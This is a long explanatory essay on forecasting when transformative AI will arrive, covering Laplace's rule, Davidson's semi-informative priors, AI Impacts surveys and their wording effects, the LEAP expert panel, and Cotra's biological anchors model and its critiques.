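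The argument also holds only if the old predictions resemble the new ones. A forecaster's base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. The success rate is zero for dated predictions of human-level AI, 14% for long-range technology forecasts by Fye's rule, and about 80% for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers. No formula picks the right class, but a sensible test is whether the cause of the old failures is still present. Simon's predictions failed largely because the computation his methods required grew exponentially with the difficulty of the problem, and a forecast that relies on different methods won't necessarily fail for the same reason. But parts of the record still apply to new forecasts, because researchers are still prone to overconfidence, and people who expect AI soon are still more likely to work on it and to publish a date.

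The weakest inference from this record is that AI must be far away because forecasters are unreliable. Someone who decides that a forecast is worthless should return to whatever they would have believed without it. To conclude that AI will come later than forecasters say, they need evidence that such forecasts tend to be too early. There is some evidence of this, since the AI pioneers and the car companies were too optimistic, but Wilbur Wright and Fermi were too pessimistic.

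Even a very bad forecasting record leaves a substantial probability that the next forecast is right. Suppose nine out of ten confident announcements that a technology is five years away turn out to be wrong. A listener who knows nothing else should give the next announcement a 10% chance of being right. That is a good reason not to believe it, but a 10% chance of a change as large as the industrial revolution within five years is far too high to ignore.

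### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a run of failures into a probability. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening in each trial, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. After *n* failures and no successes, the average value of *p*, and therefore the chance of success in the next trial, is

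1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

AI became a field of research in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, there have been 70, and the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. For the next ten years, one multiplies the chances of failing each time:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. By the same formula, the chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097.

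Seventy years of failure, with no other information, don't show that transformative AI will arrive soon or that it never will. They make its arrival in any particular year unlikely, but still leave about a one-in-eight chance that it arrives in the coming decade.

The rule has an obvious flaw at the start of the record. Applied in 1956, with no failures yet, it gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more optimistic than Herbert Simon was.

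### Counting effort instead of years

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out a more careful version in 2021, which he called semi-informative priors. It replaces Laplace's starting assumption with an explicit guess, *f*, for the chance of success in the first trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success within the next *m* trials becomes

*m* ÷ (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

If *f* is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson thought 1/300 per year was more reasonable for AGI, based partly on how often other ambitious research aims had succeeded. He also considered values from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Using 1/300 instead of 1/2 lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 12% to 2.6%. The method is called "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about research projects but ignores how close AGI seems to be.

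Davidson also questioned counting trials in years. If success depends on the work people put in, a decade with many researchers contains more trials than a decade with few. The table shows how much this matters. Its last two rows use round, invented figures. They assume that the total amount of AI research ever done doubles within ten years, and that the computation used to train the largest AI systems has doubled 80 times so far and will double 20 more times by 2036.

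| What counts as one trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance by 2036, Laplace | Chance by 2036, *f* = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% | 2.6% |
| A year since 2012, when neural networks took off | 14 | 10 | 40% | 3.1% |
| One-seventieth of all research effort so far | 70 | 70 | 50% | 16% |
| A doubling of training computation | 80 | 20 | 20% | 5.0% |

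With Laplace's rule, starting the count in 2012 raises the answer from 12% to 40%. With the more cautious starting guess, the choice of year hardly matters, but accounting for the growth of research effort still multiplies the answer by six. Using the same *f* in every row is a simplification, since Davidson chose it separately for each kind of trial. Combining several versions, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

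These figures are a starting point but are easy to misuse as a forecast. The formula would produce the same result for 2036 whether the best AI of 2026 could write software or only play checkers. Someone who starts at 8% still has to adjust for what has happened in the field, and people disagree most about the size of that adjustment.

### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

People who distrust forecasts can still make the mistake of treating ignorance as a reason to expect nothing soon. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten criticized this kind of reasoning in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that people had reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and that AI had then advanced faster than most of them expected. He pointed out that events sometimes happen soon even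 when nobody has any idea of their timing.

The "MR" in the title stands for Marginal Revolution, where Tyler Cowen had just published an essay on the dangers of AI. Cowen expected AI to change the world profoundly, and he did not say that powerful AI was far away. He compared it to the printing press, whose consequences nobody at the time could have foreseen. He claimed that every particular story about the distant future, including human extinction, is a remote possibility. He thought the United States should go ahead with AI, partly because China would not stop.

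Alexander objected that uncertainty alone cannot make a probability low. He argued that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true, and that anyone who gives it much less must have some other reason. Cowen's reason was that detailed stories about the future seldom come true, but a future in which AI changes a great deal and nothing terrible happens is also such a story. Base rates do not settle the matter either. Alexander offered two that support opposite conclusions: none of humanity's major inventions has killed everyone, but when more intelligent human species appeared in the past, the earlier ones died out.

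The 50% rule has its own problem when applied to dates, because giving a 50% chance both to AGI by 2030 and to AGI by 2040 implies that it can't arrive in between. Someone who doesn't know the date has to spread probability over time, and there is more than one natural way to do that. Suppose someone is sure only that AGI will take between one and a hundred years. If every year is equally likely, the chance of AGI within ten years is about 10%. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that one to two years has the same chance as 50 to 100, it is 50%.

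Cowen's argument is stronger when it concerns what to do. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of halting it either, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a halt. It doesn't justify waiting to see what happens either, because waiting is safe only if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the meantime.

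## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels since 2016

Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it don't account for how close AI seems to be. The people who build AI might have a better idea, and several organisations have asked them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. In each of the four rounds since 2016, researchers have given an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than in the round before. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

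### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The organisers write to everyone they can find who published at certain leading venues in the previous year. The venues were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round. The team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It first offered payment to one random group of 1,003 people but not to another of the same size, compared the reply rates, and then offered everyone $50. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, answered at least one question.

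The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) explains that the team did not want people's views about AI's dangers to affect whether they replied.

Each respondent receives a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI in 2023. Half of them were asked in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were asked for the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, then average the heights of these curves for each calendar year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it may be a year that no respondent gave.

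| Round | Sample | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The sample sizes are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the first three rounds are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and those for the last are from Portfolio. Some articles give 2059 for the 2022 round, which was the original figure. Small improvements to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

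For the latest round, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so the 2042 figure reflects opinions that are now two years old.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI barely changed. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The addition of four venues in 2023 doesn't explain the 13-year shift, because researchers from those venues gave much the same answers as the others. If researchers had already taken all the available evidence into account, new evidence should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. Both large changes were towards earlier dates, which suggests that progress surprised the researchers, though two changes are too few to prove that they habitually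 underestimate it.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years ahead, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead. The organisers had assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs.

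Adamczewski's table of the raw answers also shows the effect. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for the odds to be even, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only when they were asked about 40 years. This is plausibly because people take the years in a question as a hint about what is normal. Someone who reads "40 years" may conclude that a wait that long is reasonable to consider, while someone who has to supply a number may start from the present.

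Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, and AI Impacts weights them equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

Wording can matter even more when probabilities are small. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people put the chance of human extinction almost a million times lower when they saw examples such as the risk of death by lightning and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace knows of nobody else who has observed such an effect, and so doubts that it undermines the AI Impacts results.

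### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The largest effect comes from asking about the automation of every occupation, called full automation of labour, instead of every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close, but they were 56 years apart in the latest round and over a century apart in 2022. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so nobody contradicted themselves and the gap can't come from a difference between the two groups.

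Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause. They list several possibilities, and the survey's own data count against some of them.

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expected a war or another catastrophe might have given later dates for occupations. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 data, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. Disasters could explain the whole difference only if respondents were extremely pessimistic and saw at least a 60% chance that one would derail science by then, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

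People may also have interpreted the words differently, though this probably explains less than it seems to. "Occupation" might bring to mind plumbers and nurses, while "task" suggests something done on a computer. But when the survey asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common categories of answers in the preprint were computing and mathematics (91 answers) and science (77), ahead of health care (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Most of these jobs involve little physical work.

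Respondents may have confused what AI will be able to do with what will be adopted, and this is harder to rule out. Both questions tell them to think about feasibility, but an occupation is paid work, which can lead people to think about licences, unions and customers. If many respondents did so, the 2098 forecast partly reflects how fast they expect AI to spread.

The order of the questions may matter too. Before people gave a date for full automation, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just decided that a particular job will last until 2100 can't consistently say that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. People who got the HLMI question had no such reminder, and may have pictured a typical task when they read "every task". If so, the later date,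 for full automation, is the more carefully considered one. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer the HLMI question.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that respondents chose not to think very hard and simply assumed that life would go on as normal. He asks whether they expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for generations without taking people's jobs. The survey takes about 15 minutes, so hasty answers are likely. But carelessness alone would scatter the answers in both directions, and in all four rounds the date for automating occupations has been much later than the date for such AI. Haste could produce that pattern only if it made respondents rely on the same cues in the question.

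Another result supports the earlier date. The survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in six years, it would need another 18 at the same speed. The median of these extrapolations in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. However, each researcher judged only one area, and HLMI can't be reached until the slowest area gets to human level.

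### How the choice of statistics moves the date

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and got a median date of 2073 instead of 2047, without asking anyone a new question.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), average of individual curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average of individual curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of individual curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

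(The published paper gives 2116 for the middle figure in the second row.)

Two choices account for most of the change. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which gives a later date than the answers about tasks alone. Adamczewski also took the median of the individual curves instead of the average. If three people put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 75%, the average is 30% but the median is 10%. If the same people give 40%, 95% and 99% for 2090, the average is 78% and the median is 95%. A few people who expect automation soon raise the average in the early years, and a few doubters lower it in the late ones. The median therefore makes the group look more certain than the average does.

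Most other ways of combining the answers fail. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives a wait of about 784,000 years for an even chance of full automation, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For two forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary average gives about 5%. But many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve is enough to pull the geometric mean to the same extreme.

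The shape of the fitted curves mattered little. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly, and the overall result hardly changed.

The 2073 date may still be wrong. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that the two questions should be combined, and very little that the median is better than the average. If people who answered about occupations were thinking of adoption, the combined date mixes forecasts of two different things. But Adamczewski also found that other writers had reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so readers mostly saw the earlier date. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one. The 2023 summary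 would then be that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

### LEAP and the question of what the panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can tell when people change their minds, which a new sample can't show directly. Its members include AI scientists, business leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how important AI is likely to be in 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

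In the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would exist, defining it as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, and their median date was 2047. A footnote to the published results describes the milestone differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human, but it doesn't require success in every occupation.

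LEAP asks its members to forecast how the panel will vote because nobody can directly measure whether an AI does 90% of the useful tasks in every office job, while a vote at least settles the question by a known method. But a forecast of votes can be mistaken for the probability of the event itself. In an earlier LEAP question, from 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this expected share of votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

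The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. One panelist might see a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress, in which case nobody will. That panelist would answer 51%, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A panelist who is certain that opinion will split almost evenly would also answer 51%. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

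The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. But the answer is still a forecast of colleagues' opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks sceptical panelists will take another six years to accept it, should answer 2046. The remaining 20% is also ambiguous, because it includes both futures in which nobody builds AGI this century and futures in which somebody does but the panel disagrees about it. Few of today's panelists will be alive to vote in 2100, so they are partly predicting the standards of people who have not yet joined the panel.

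### What such medians are worth

People often object that those who reply to a survey differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The differences that AI Impacts could measure are small. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as the average person, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Even if they made up half of everyone invited, correcting for their lower response rate would move the date by only about a year (0.5 × 0.16 × 11 ≈ 0.9). That is far less than the effect of switching between asking about fixed years and asking about fixed probabilities.

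Some selection biases are harder to correct. Portfolio reports that the latest round probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Researchers at these companies know most about unreleased systems, but they also have financial reasons to believe in rapid progress. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

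The disagreement among respondents is a bigger problem. When Adamczewski combined the questions, a quarter of the 2023 respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery, while 19.4% thought present methods are enough. If the majority is right, the date of AGI depends on a discovery, which is harder to predict than the completion of an engineering project.

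Opinions differ so widely that many researchers must be badly wrong, as Grace concedes in the FAQ. A large sample can cancel out errors in different directions but not an error that most people share, and the wording effects show that thousands of researchers' answers can shift in the same direction. A survey of 2,778 people therefore gives a quite precise estimate of the average opinion among AI researchers, but not of when transformative AI will arrive.

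Short-term forecasting results don't yet show whose timelines deserve more weight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as well as people who expected it later.

The surveys are better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of when human-level AI will arrive. They show that researchers disagree about whether it is near or far away. Because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost unchanged, its surveys also show that opinion has shifted considerably since 2022.

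For someone deciding when to prepare, the date by which respondents see a 10% chance may be more useful than the median, because being unprepared could do serious harm. The two question wordings also produce closer 10% dates. In 2023 these were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation of labour, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians.

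## Estimating AI's arrival from the computing power of the brain

Survey respondents don't have to explain the dates they give. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date in steps that readers could inspect and change. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and when somebody could afford that much. The answer was about 2050. This forecast became the best-known AI timeline of the early 2020s, and many forecasters now think its date was much too late.

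### From the brain to a training bill

Cotra estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication by a computer. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That gives between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, and a computer may need several FLOP to imitate each one. Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing power, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

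This is only the cost of running the model. Training it costs far more, and Cotra estimated the cost as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the 10¹⁶ FLOP the model uses per second of experience. *N* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but might be years for learning a new profession. Cotra called *H* the biggest source of uncertainty and used three versions, with typical values of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. With *N* rounded to 10¹⁴, the formula gives about 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, all within a factor of about three of Cotra's medians.

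Cotra also considered anchors that don't depend on the size of today's neural networks. A person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on more text than a person could read in a hundred lifetimes.

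The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all the nervous systems that led to ours. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons evolved, that adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
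|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about a thousandth as efficiently as a person | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Seconds to minutes of experience per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (750 million), with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Minutes to days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
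| Neural network, long horizon | Hours to decades per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | AI research has to repeat the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | Not given | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took 10²³ FLOP and about $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if that much were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it.

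The weights are personal judgements, as Cotra acknowledged. Adding them in order, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, brings the total past 50% at the medium-horizon anchor. That anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is roughly a hundred billion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Three trends and a date

Cotra expected three trends to close this gap. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The cost of the most expensive training run would rise to $1 billion by 2025, then double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

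A simplified example shows how such a model behaves. Suppose the requirement is ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond what anyone can afford, and the three trends together close half an order a year. The wait is

10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 years.

If the true requirement is a thousand times larger or smaller than estimated, the gap changes by three orders of magnitude and the date moves by 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years. So including a rough guess, such as one about prehistoric worms, doesn't by itself make a model absurd. An error in the rate of progress matters more because it affects the time needed to close the whole gap. At one order of magnitude a year instead of half, the same gap closes in ten years instead of twenty.

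With Cotra's own figures, this arithmetic gives a date close to the published one. She expected $1 billion to buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, eight orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon requirement. Her three trends together narrow that gap by about a third of an order of magnitude a year, so it would close after 24 years, in 2049.

*Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050. Strictly, the model estimates when the computation becomes affordable, and somebody would still have to carry out the training.

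### Moravec's 2010 and the trick that never works

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to forecast AI's arrival decades before Cotra did. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, around 2010. Supercomputers were faster than that by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's speed about tenfold and expected cheap machines with human ability in the 2020s.

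*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses Moravec as the main example of a method it calls "the trick that never works". The essay is partly an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with Moravec and later with Open Philanthropy. He objects that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. He also expects researchers to find a better way to build AI long before they have enough computing power to make the current one work by brute force. In a passage that Alexander's post quotes, he predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

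Cotra's model corrects Moravec's most obvious mistake. Moravec estimated when a computer could run a mind, as if the program would then be easy to find, while Cotra estimated the computing power needed to find it by training. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years too, so the forecast was not being pushed back as time passed. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and Moravec's failure shows how much a plausible calculation can leave out.

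Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and thought that Cotra mostly did too, but he considered the model useful for setting limits on the date. If an expensive way of building transformative AI will probably be affordable by some year, it will probably arrive by that year, and a cheaper method would only bring it forward. Cotra's report contains a version of this argument, with a 90% chance that the computation of the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020.

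*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questions whether evolution provides such a limit. Evolution found intelligence by searching among possible organisms, but nobody knows how to specify a set of computer programs that contains an intelligent one and can be searched efficiently. Without such a set, even 10⁴¹ FLOP might produce nothing useful.

Karnofsky's defence also fits badly with the use of 2050 as a median. A forecaster who thinks cheaper methods may well come first should put the median earlier than the date when the expensive method becomes affordable. Delays in building the system could justify a later median, but the two corrections would cancel out only by coincidence. Cotra later wrote that the model's probabilities had been close to her overall view in 2020, so she did not treat them only as a limit.

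### The move to 2040

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had in mind an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At a growth rate of a third of an order of magnitude a year, correcting that mistake alone moves the forecast about three years earlier.

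Cotra acknowledged that social pressure could bias her new estimate in either direction. She might change it too little because a large revision could make her earlier work look unreasonable. But most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

She has since given a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about 5% and 10% by the same dates. The newer forecast is for an easier milestone, which explains part of the fivefold difference.

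### Algorithms, spending and the same model with other inputs

The largest identified error was in the speed of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) draws on a 2025 evaluation by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 model with data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model is a successor to Cotra's that adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Most of the criticisms apply to Cotra's model too.

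| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. About three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Much of the rest comes from companies training their models for longer, which Cotra and Davidson left out. A gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years to close at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but less than ten years at 10.7 times.

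Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the best program of 2012 fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. This was reasonable, but she should have assumed faster progress. The adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the rest came from the study's figure. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

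Other evidence supports the higher figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had been a technical adviser on Cotra's report. Much earlier, a reader commenting on the 2022 update had asked whether Cotra still assumed a halving time of 2.5 years, since newer data suggested one year.

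Cotra did much better on spending. Superforecasters in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament answered questions that correspond roughly to some of her inputs, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and expected that cost to double only every 8.4 years afterwards. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost had already passed $35 million by 2023. At that point Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 still looked more than ten times too high, and she had become less confident in it, but Alexander judges that she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres.

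The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, though their question was only about recognising images. This didn't help the final date, because their pessimism about prices and spending outweighed it:

| Version of the model | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs, 2020 | 2052 |
| Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, 2022 | about 2090 |
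| Davidson's model, 2023 | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, 2025 | 2030 |

Closely related models gave dates sixty years apart. The superforecasters didn't believe the model even when it used their own numbers. With those numbers, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%, using a strict definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

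Epoch AI has also built a model, the Direct Approach, that estimates the required computation from scaling laws instead of from the brain. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors decrease as its training grows. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI with the default inputs. Later forecasters extrapolated from what AI systems can already do.

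### The requirement nobody has checked

Alexander concludes that one badly estimated input ruined an otherwise excellent model. He finds it reassuring that correcting the inputs gives 2030, which matches current opinion among the people he follows. But agreement with current opinion is weak support for a forecast, and opinion is less settled than he suggests. He writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, yet in spring 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI.

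*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that Alexander excuses too much, because estimating how much computation AGI needs was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, kept the structure of her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the computation required.

Nobody can settle this until somebody has met the requirement. Alexander thinks the evidence already excludes the short-horizon anchor, since AI can do tasks that take people seconds and hasn't transformed the world. He seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of a training example. Cotra wrote that skills learned from short examples might carry over to long tasks, and systems that began by learning to predict the next word now do tasks that take people hours, which is, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon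 anchor.

The anchors also imply testable dates. If effective compute started at about 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and has grown tenfold a year, it passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025. At that rate, it will reach the short-horizon anchor around 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 or 2032. If growth continues at that rate and transformative AI still hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, the estimate of the requirement was probably too low, and the original date of 2050 may look more plausible than it does now.

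### A model or a decorated guess

Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative one available, with some caveats. Alexander noted in 2022 that Cotra's report was described as informal but ran to 169 pages and would probably affect millions of dollars in grants. Cotra had asked readers not to share its main graphs widely on social media.

The date was mostly a guess, because it depended on weights that Cotra chose by intuition and on a rate of algorithmic progress that she had hardly researched. The model also made the date look more certain than it was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out in 2022 that it used fixed numbers for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. If Cotra had used a range of plausible values for each, the model would have given early dates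 more probability, and readers could have seen how much the forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic progress.

The separate steps were more useful than the date because critics could replace a step they rejected and see how the date changed, which they can't do with a survey median.

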